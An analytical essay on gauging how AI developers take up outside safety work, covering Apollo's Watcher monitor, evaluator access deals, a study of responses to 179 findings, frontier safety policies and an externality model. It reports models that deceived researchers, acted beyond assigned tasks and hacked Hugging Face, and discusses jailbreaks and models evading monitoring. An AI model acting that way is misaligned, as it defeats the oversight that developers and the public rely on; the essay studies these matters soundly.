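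But even a paying customer notices some faults much sooner than others. Apollo reports that Watcher catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent. Suppose a customer's agents take 10,000 harmless actions a day and cause one severe failure a month. Watcher might raise up to 100 false alarms a day, and the customer's engineers would complain the same day. It would miss a severe failure only about once every 14 months, and the customer might not notice even then if the agent hid what it had done.

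Apollo will therefore learn quickly from customers how to make Watcher cheaper and less annoying, but much more slowly whether it catches deception, the danger Apollo exists to study. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* says that Watcher is meant to catch deception and attempts to escape oversight as well as ordinary security problems. Customers buy these protections together, so a sale doesn't tell Apollo which ones they wanted. Apollo could learn more from how customers configure the product, especially if they kept paying for deception checks that had never found anything.

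A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay who was considering building a similar product raised a further worry. If companies hold back from using AI because it is unreliable, a good monitor may mainly help them use more of it. Hobbhahn agreed that monitors could plausibly make AI applications more effective, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models. He judged the risk low and the benefits high. Sales don't show who is right, because customers would buy Watcher in either case.

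An invitation to test brings in less money and comes with more conditions, but it can bring Apollo closer to the models it is most worried about. Watcher's customers mostly use models that developers have already released. Even if they all renew, Apollo won't learn from them how Watcher would perform against a more capable model that a developer still uses only internally.

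## Kinds of uptake, from a mention to a changed decision

A developer that lists Apollo Research among its testing partners has taken up Apollo's work, and so has a developer that cancels a launch because of something Apollo found. But cancelling a launch costs far more than listing a partner, so it is much better evidence that the developer took the work seriously. Uptake comes in at least six kinds, listed here by roughly how much the user gives up:

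1. **Naming** the organization as a partner takes a line in an announcement.
2. **Granting access** to a model, or to staff and documents, takes staff time and risks a leak.
3. **Printing its results** in a system card lets rivals, customers and journalists read them.
4. **Running its method in-house** takes engineers' time and may turn up results the company would rather not have.
5. **Fixing a problem it reported** takes more work and can make the model less useful.
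6. **Delaying or restricting a model** because of a finding costs revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals.

The order isn't strict. A developer gives up more by granting outsiders employee-level access for months than by publishing a flattering paragraph about itself.

### Names, access and printed results

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The assessors' names alone do not show how much access the agreements give them.

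People have read too much into an evaluator's connections to AI companies. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that many people in AI safety thought METR routinely got access to models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. A donor who supported METR because it was supposedly close to the labs would have been relying on uptake that had apparently stopped.

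Companies also have reasons to want partners they can name. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on safety, and its company survey includes six questions about external testing before deployment.

Giving access is a bigger commitment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. OpenAI kept more control over METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it reserved the right to block some of METR's conclusions. Governments get access too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

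If an agreement has an exit clause, a developer can keep adverse findings from the public. Even after an evaluator has had weeks of access to the developer's internal systems, outsiders may see only a mention that a review took place.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluation results are useful now that key companies have committed to giving evaluators access. An evaluator with access may still be unable to run a convincing test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. Or the evaluator may run a good test and find a hazard, but the developer may launch the model anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for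 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

The number of access agreements an evaluator has therefore measures its opportunities to produce evidence. To learn what came of them, the evaluator also has to look at what it could test and what the developer did with the results. To make part of this easier for outsiders, Brundage and colleagues propose "AI Assurance Levels", a scale that would standardize what auditors can and can't conclude.

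Printing an outsider's results exposes the developer to more criticism, at least if the results are unflattering. The GPT-5.6 system card includes METR's finding about cheating. Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI included the exercise in its overall assessment of both models and printed the results in their system cards.

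But the developer has a lot of influence over what appears, as when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that once a model is out, evaluators can publish without approval if they test the public version independently. To judge how much the developer conceded by printing a result, an evaluator can compare the system card with its own full report and see which findings are missing.

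### Running an outsider's method

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported scores on some version of it in the documents they published with their models. Judged only by the number of adopters, this was close to the best result SecureBio could have had.

OpenAI, though, ran an easier version for its model o3. SecureBio recommends asking a model to identify every correct answer to a question, whereas OpenAI asked it to pick a single correct one from a list. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much this mattered:

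| Version of the test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's: pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| SecureBio's: identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments, but o3 was clearly better on SecureBio's version of the test. The easier test in OpenAI's report may have left no room for a more capable model to score higher.

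There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide anything. It stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But the test was valuable for safety because it could detect this kind of progress, and it lost much of that value in the form OpenAI reported. SecureBio discovered this by testing both models itself, and couldn't have discovered it by counting adopters.

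Reed and his co-authors were mainly interested in how well developers report their tests. They compared the three documents with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities that McCaslin and others had proposed. For most tests, two of the authors scored the document independently, and all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their scores to the companies' safety teams for comment.

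At least one document fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. No document met the other 7. These totals overstate the developers' performance because they take the best score from any of the three documents. The report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any single test. The report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

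Some of the gaps affect what a reader would conclude about danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. None of the three developers fully described how they had tried to get the best performance out of their model or specified what result would have proved their conclusions wrong.

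All three documents came out before STREAM, so it can't have caused the overlap. This makes the comparison useful as a baseline. If a developer's next report meets 14 criteria where its last one met 11, STREAM could account for at most 3 of them, and some of those might have appeared anyway. Without the earlier comparison, all 14 might have looked like uptake.

### Fixes and delays

Some outside findings lead to repairs, as when OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a more regular process, in which OpenAI asks its own staff and outsiders to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and then works to block them. OpenAI also checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. An outsider's discovery can therefore stay useful after the first repair, because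 OpenAI may test later models against the same jailbreak.

OpenAI credits "internal and external" testing together for these repairs, so readers can't tell how many of them outsiders prompted. An evaluator that submitted a jailbreak can try it again on the new model, and if it no longer works, the evaluator knows that something changed.

There seems to be no clear public example of the sixth kind of uptake, in which a developer delays or restricts a frontier model because of a named safety organization's finding. OpenAI held back two models in 2026, but the company's statements and press reports suggest the reasons were its own tests and a security incident.

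The first was GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, and that it would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the announcement to OpenAI's internal evaluations. The release had also slipped because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took a week to learn of the hack and afterwards stopped training new models for two weeks (Fortune, 2026).

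Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the press reports that, in internal testing, the model hadn't followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had tried to act beyond its assigned tasks.

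OpenAI was therefore willing to make a real sacrifice in response to a safety finding. Gangwar notes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The sacrifice was smaller than it might have been, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy.

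Timing is one likely reason a company's own tests have led to a delay when outsiders' tests apparently haven't. OpenAI's staff can test a model throughout its development, and GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone could use it inside the company. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. A delay is also more expensive by then, since the company has a launch date and customers waiting.

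Outside work may still have contributed to the GPT-6.1 decision. A company's internal tests can include methods that safety organizations invented, and a researcher who learned to look for deception from an Apollo paper may not mention the paper when she reports a failure. If that happened here, the work contributed, uncredited, to the kind of uptake that demands the most from a developer. An organization could find out by asking the people who ran the tests which methods they used and where they learned them.

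### What companies did about 179 significant findings

Individual examples can't show how often developers respond. Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

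Most of the findings gave companies nothing to fix. The authors classed a finding as adverse only if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. The last condition is fair to the companies because it uses the industry's own standards. All three conditions were met by 211 findings, and 179 of those also met criteria for significant risk that the authors had set in advance.

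For each of the 179, the authors looked for a specific and proportionate response. It had to be a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company itself had to have publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The authors found no such response for 154 (86.0%).

Suppose an evaluator reports that a certain phrasing gets a model to help plan a cyberattack. It counts as a response if the company blocks the phrasing and credits the evaluator in the next system card. It doesn't count if the company blocks the phrasing quietly, announces only that it has made the model more robust, or never mentions the fix and only the evaluator reports it. If the company blocks that exact phrasing but a dozen close variants still work, someone has to judge whether the response was proportionate, and reasonable people might disagree.

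The authors also looked for policy uptake and found it for 40 findings, though only one case involved binding action. That is 19% of all 211 adverse findings, which isn't directly comparable with the companies' 14% because the denominators differ. The 32 lesser findings could change either figure a good deal. If all 40 cases of policy uptake concerned significant risks, the rate for significant risks would be 22%. If 32 of the cases concerned the lesser findings, it would be only 4%.

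Of the 1,120 findings, 909 weren't classed as adverse, so the 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of what evaluators told them.

### What public silence shows

The Belfer Center study measured public, credited responses. A safety organization wants to know how often developers act, whether or not they announce it. If the authors found every public response, and the companies described their responses truthfully, the two are related like this:

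share with a credited public response = share acted on × share of those actions that the company publicly credits

The left side is 25 ÷ 179, or about 14%. Nobody has measured how often companies credit outsiders when they act, and the answer makes an enormous difference:

| If companies publicly credit this share of their actions | then they acted on this share of the findings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
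| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

So the study can't rule out that developers acted on all 179 findings, although they would be unlikely to do that and disclose so little of it.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator waiting to hear about a single finding. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will act on the finding, and that developers that act give public credit 28% of the time. If it sees no public credit, it should still think there is a 42% chance that the developer acted. If developers that act gave credit 90% of the time, that chance would be only 9%.

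Companies have good reason to keep some repairs quiet, since a detailed account of a fixed jailbreak may help attackers find another. A safeguard may also address several findings at once, along with problems the company's staff had already noticed, which makes it unclear whom to credit. Some of the findings were also recent. A company that read one in late August 2026 had less than three months to build a safeguard and write about it before the study came out.

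Confidentiality can also stop the evaluator from filling the gap. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published as illustrations, OpenAI's confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by such terms may need permission to mention that OpenAI repaired a fault. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The evaluator could then give its donors a fuller account, but two years is a long time when a developer may release several models in one month.

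But companies also have reasons to advertise their responses. Crediting an evaluator takes little effort once the repair is done, and it makes the company look careful. OpenAI, for example, published which of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations it had adopted. If developers made many more repairs of this kind, it is a little surprising that they took public credit for only 25 of 179.

The study and OpenAI's account of its external testing can both be true, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI says that third-party assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, and gives the gpt-oss review as one example. That review changed OpenAI's testing procedure. A study that counts mitigations might leave it out, because changing a testing procedure isn't the same as changing the model or restricting who can use it. OpenAI also chose its own examples, so they show that outside work can influence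 a developer, but not how often it does. None of them is a launch that OpenAI postponed.

The study could include only published findings, so the true rate of response to all findings could be higher or lower than the rate for published ones. It misses successes when an evaluator reports a vulnerability privately, the developer fixes it and neither of them publishes anything. It also misses cases where a developer uses an exit clause to keep a damaging finding from the public and then does nothing about it. Nobody outside the companies knows which happens more often.

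The authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify. The study supports that claim. It also suggests that a safety organization shouldn't assume its adverse findings led to anything unless it has checked. A funder could ask each evaluator to keep a list of its adverse findings, what the developer did about each one, and how the evaluator knows.

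Some evaluators could do this already by testing the next version of the model, but a developer that dislikes the question can refuse them access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to document what they did about the findings and justify it to both the organization that tested them and a body that oversees such organizations. The testers would then retest as extensively as the problem warrants, to check that the fix works in real use and hasn't caused related faults.

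Under such a rule, silence would be a violation, and therefore strong evidence that the company hadn't acted. Retesting would also catch repairs that a company claimed but hadn't made, which the Belfer Center study's method would count as responses if the company described them convincingly. The proposal would send the full report to the company and the oversight body, and provide anonymous, aggregate information about matters such as recurring failures. If donors saw only the aggregates, they still couldn't tell whether a company had acted on a particular evaluator's finding, but the evaluator would know and could use that to decide what to test next.

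## Frontier safety policies as a widely adopted method

METR's most widely adopted idea is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published plan for what it will do when its models become capable of something dangerous. When METR proposed the idea in September 2023, it hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies.

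### One threshold and its safeguards

The policies use if-then rules. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and commits to having certain safeguards ready by the time a model has that ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer is supposed to stop.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons called CBRN-3. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic then had to apply a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

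Some of these safeguards make the model harder to misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers. For example, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model.

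METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes what Anthropic promised to do if it couldn't apply ASL-3 safeguards in time. Anthropic would first try stopgaps such as blocking more of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if it couldn't protect them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until security was good enough.

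Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold that required them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety policies and later joined Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

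### From one policy to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023). It wanted each policy to cover five things:

- which abilities would make it unsafe to continue
- which protections the developer needs
- how it will test for early warning signs
- whether it is prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections quickly
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

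METR hoped the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found a danger. It also hoped companies would work out the practical details, so that governments could later write better rules. But it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Anthropic published the first policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's post. Karnofsky recalls developing and pitching the idea with METR that year, so METR may have influenced the policy even though its post came later. Anthropic might still have written a similar policy without Karnofsky and METR.

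OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR doesn't count. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

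Most of the twelve policies therefore didn't reflect independent judgments that METR's idea was good. Many companies had made the same promise at the same summit. Williams and Freund of GovAI, which researches AI governance, also observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modeled their policies on Anthropic's.

### What the companies adopted

METR checked which elements each policy contains:

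| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

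Most of the policies include conditions for halting a release or halting development, which could stop a company from doing what it wants. How these conditions are worded matters more than how many policies include them. METR counts Microsoft, Naver and xAI as all having conditions for halting a release. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Naver says only that there may "in theory" be cases where it shouldn't deploy a system. One of xAI's conditions is that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

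In a more demanding assessment, researchers scored the same companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and marked companies down for writing "may" instead of "will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave a total of 51%. A company at the median could therefore nearly triple its score by copying text that its competitors have already published, but it would still be only about halfway to the researchers' standard.

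That standard is deliberately high, and companies in older industries had decades to reach it. The researchers scored only what companies wrote, so a careful company that publishes little could score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. Their organization had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But some gaps don't depend on fine judgments. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system, which is METR's main concern, was 6%. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

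Some companies have also weakened their policies. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, also omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds, which xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded on hacking tests in July. Google DeepMind removed a numerical definition of dangerous progress in AI research and added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

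### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. Anthropic had committed to stop building more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

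Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, and he saw little benefit to the public in that. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the threshold, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Any if-then rule that a company applies to itself has this problem, because the more a pause would hurt the company, the less an outsider can learn from its announcement that it doesn't need one.

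The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards, but stronger protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had accepted Anthropic's continued development of more capable models because they thought the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Both men think the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to admit it, but they object that the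 company benefited from a promise it wasn't going to keep.

Anthropic can reply that the promise always had limits. The old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and METR's original proposal had recommended such a clause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and didn't correct people who thought the commitment was binding. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

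The change also matters for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz argues that much of the reason for supporting them was that their tests could show whether the condition in an if-then commitment had been met. If no developer will stop when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, a better test may still inform the public, but it won't lead to a pause.

### Cheap promises or a model for legislators

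Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before ever having to act on it. A leading developer could lose its position by pausing, so developers may have kept the parts of METR's idea that were easy to follow and dropped the harder ones. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. But Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, had argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that early policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely. If he was right, Anthropic dropped part of what made the policy useful.

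The ASL-3 safeguards fit this explanation less well. Anthropic had to build the classifiers, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get several departments with other priorities to cooperate. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company wouldn't have made its models as hard to misuse as it did. He has an interest in saying so, but he also admits he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Anthropic kept these safeguards when it could have dropped them along with the commitment to pause. So it seems to have kept the measures it could sustain while its competitors did less, including some that took a lot of work.

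A more hopeful interpretation is that the voluntary policies mattered mainly because they gave legislators something to copy. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If this interpretation is right, METR could succeed even if every company had adopted its policy for appearances, because a company can't escape a legal requirement by revising its policy.

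The laws' contents help to show which interpretation is right. If legislators had treated the policies as a minimum and built on them, the laws should require things that companies had been avoiding. But Karnofsky thinks the most promising laws mainly require developers to have a policy of this general kind, and that none comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds and safeguards, but lets them write it themselves. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a requirement would slow the industry down, so it is much easier to require what companies already do.

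The European Union's code of practice is a partial exception. Companies that sign it agree to keep developing or offering a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This is close to the commitment Anthropic dropped, although each company still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

Both interpretations therefore seem partly right. California law allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause but still required it to publish a framework. The companies' choices influenced which parts of METR's idea became law, and legislators mostly adopted the parts that companies had found tolerable. It is harder to know how much credit METR deserves for the laws, because legislators might have required some kind of safety plan even without a voluntary example to copy.

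Later events could provide better evidence. If signatories that never published a policy do so once a law applies to them, the law has achieved something that voluntary adoption didn't. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft now remove their conditions for halting development, that would suggest they kept those conditions only while doing so required no sacrifice.

### What METR could learn from twelve adopters

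METR could tell from the number of adopters that its idea was usable. Companies as different as Naver and NVIDIA managed to write policies that their lawyers and executives agreed to publish. METR could also see that the idea was spreading beyond the companies that first showed interest.

METR could learn much less about whether companies would keep their promises. Suppose METR thought there was a 50% chance that a given developer would pause when its policy required it to. Suppose also that 90% of developers that would pause publish a policy, and that 80% of those that wouldn't pause do too, because a policy requires little of them until their models approach the threshold. Seeing the policy should raise METR's estimate only from 50% to about 53%. Eleven more policies wouldn't add much if the companies had all made the same promise in Seoul.

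METR compared the texts of the policies as well as counting them, and its *Published company policies* says that listing a document isn't an endorsement. But even a careful reading can't show how long a commitment will last. In December 2025, METR correctly listed Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, and eleven weeks later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

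People inside the company had known for much longer that the commitment was in trouble. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, saw an early draft of the new policy, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode". METR could learn from people like Karnofsky which requirements they thought the company could meet and which they expected it to abandon.

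## Why adoption and risk reduction can come apart

METR's idea of a frontier safety policy survived mainly in forms that companies could accept. This could happen without any cynicism on the companies' part, because a developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure while most of the benefit goes to the public. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. A simple model shows how an externality can make the work that developers adopt differ from the work that reduces risk.

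### A developer with four offers

Suppose that safety organizations offer a developer four pieces of work. Three numbers describe each one, all in the same unit, say millions of dollars:

- *g* is the developer's own gain, for example from fewer embarrassing failures or a better reputation.
- *c* is the developer's cost, including staff time, computing and delay.
- *r* is the benefit to everyone else from the change in risk. It is negative if the work leaves other people less safe.

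The developer adopts the work if *g* is greater than *c*. The value to everyone, including the developer, is *g* + *r* − *c*. Safety organizations exist to increase *r*, but *r* does not affect the developer's choice.

| Work (all numbers invented) | g | c | r | Developer's net gain | Adopted? | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness test, which catches insulting answers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 4 |
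| Jailbreak scan, which finds prompts that defeat the safeguards | 4 | 2 | 20 | 2 | Yes | 22 |
| Sabotage audit, which spends months checking whether models evade monitoring inside the company | 1 | 6 | 40 | −5 | No | 35 |
| Weak biology test, which passes dangerous models | 5 | 1 | −10 | 4 | Yes | −6 |

The developer adopts three of the four, including the weak biology test, which does harm. It refuses the sabotage audit, which is worth more than the other three combined. The developer's order of preference is the exact reverse of the public's. A funder who counted adoptions would see a success rate of 75%, but the adopted work has a total value of 20. If the developer had adopted the sabotage audit instead of the weak biology test, the total would have been 61.

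These numbers show that uptake can mislead a funder, but they don't show that it usually does. Uptake would be a good guide if the work that helps developers most also tended to help the public most. The jailbreak scan helps both, because a criminal who uses a jailbreak harms his victims and embarrasses the developer. The interests of developers and the public probably overlap least for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the disaster.

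The weak biology test does harm because the developer trusts its result. Without the test, the developer would have kept strong safeguards in case the model was dangerous. Once the model passes, the developer relaxes them.

Even safety work that does what it promises can reduce risk by less than expected, because people take more risks when they feel safer. Economists call this risk compensation. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Similarly, if a safeguard halves the chance that a model causes an accident, and the developer responds by releasing a model that is otherwise twice as dangerous, the public is no safer, though it may get a more useful product.

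Many people at AI companies care about the public, which the model leaves out. Suppose the developer values each dollar of benefit to others at a fraction *w* of a dollar of its own. It then adopts the work if *g* + *w* × *r* is greater than *c*. It would accept the sabotage audit if *w* were more than one eighth, so even modest concern for the public could change its decision. But caring about the public wouldn't lead it to reject the weak biology test, because it thinks that test makes people safer.

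Competition makes such concern harder to act on. A developer that accepts the sabotage audit takes a loss of 5 that a less scrupulous rival avoids. If the careful company falls behind, a company that never checks for sabotage may end up with the most capable models, and the public would lose some of the 40 it was supposed to gain. A law requiring every developer to accept the audit would avoid this, as would a payment of more than 5 to each developer, which the public could easily afford out of a benefit of 40. In either case, adoption would no longer be evidence of whether developers found the audit useful.

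### Deworming drugs in Kenya

Families in western Kenya faced a similar choice in 2001, when some schools began charging for deworming drugs. Intestinal worms spread through soil and water contaminated with infected feces, so treating one child also protects her neighbors. In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), Kremer and Miguel cite their earlier estimate that three quarters of the benefit of treatment goes to others through reduced transmission.

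A charity had been giving out the drugs free at 50 schools for two or three years. Then 25 of the schools, chosen at random, began charging a fee that averaged about $0.30 a child, roughly a fifth of what the treatment cost to provide. At the schools that charged, 19% of households got the drugs, compared with 75% where treatment stayed free.

The fee didn't direct the drugs to the children who needed them most, because sicker pupils were no more likely to pay. The exact price also mattered little. The charity charged per family, so parents with several children at the school paid less per child, but take-up fell sharply among them too.

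Learning more about the drugs made parents less interested in them. Parents were about 3 percentage points less likely to have their own child treated for each additional friend or relative whose children attended a school that had received the drugs early. They were also more likely to call the drugs "not effective". Kremer and Miguel think these parents had learned how little their own family would benefit, and suspect that some were disappointed when their children caught worms again. A developer could likewise lose interest in a safety measure after learning more about it, even if the measure was still just as valuable to the public.

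Pupils' stated plans also didn't predict what they did. The researchers asked a random group of pupils whether they planned to take the drugs, and 98% said yes. Only 54% of pupils in that part of the study, which included schools that charged for the drugs, took them. A safety organization that asks developers whether they would be interested in a free audit should expect a similar gap between interest and uptake.

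But externalities can't fully explain the low take-up. Suppose the families who refused to pay had correctly judged that treatment was worth less than $0.30 to their own child. If the child received a quarter of the total benefit, the total was less than $1.20, which is below the treatment's cost of $1.49. So if treating those children was worth the money, their parents must have undervalued what their own children would gain, or been too short of cash to pay for it. Kremer and Miguel point out that the benefits are easy to miss because children's nutrition improves gradually over months. Developers might also refuse useful work because they underestimate what it would do for them. A safety organization can fix that by showing them the evidence, but this wouldn't help if most of the benefit went to others.

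Researchers still disagree about how much deworming achieves. In *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015) found several errors in the original analysis of the Kenyan data. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, the most important error was in the estimate of benefits to nearby schools, where the code counted only pupils at the nearest 12 schools. After correcting the errors, Aiken and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on worm infections at other schools.

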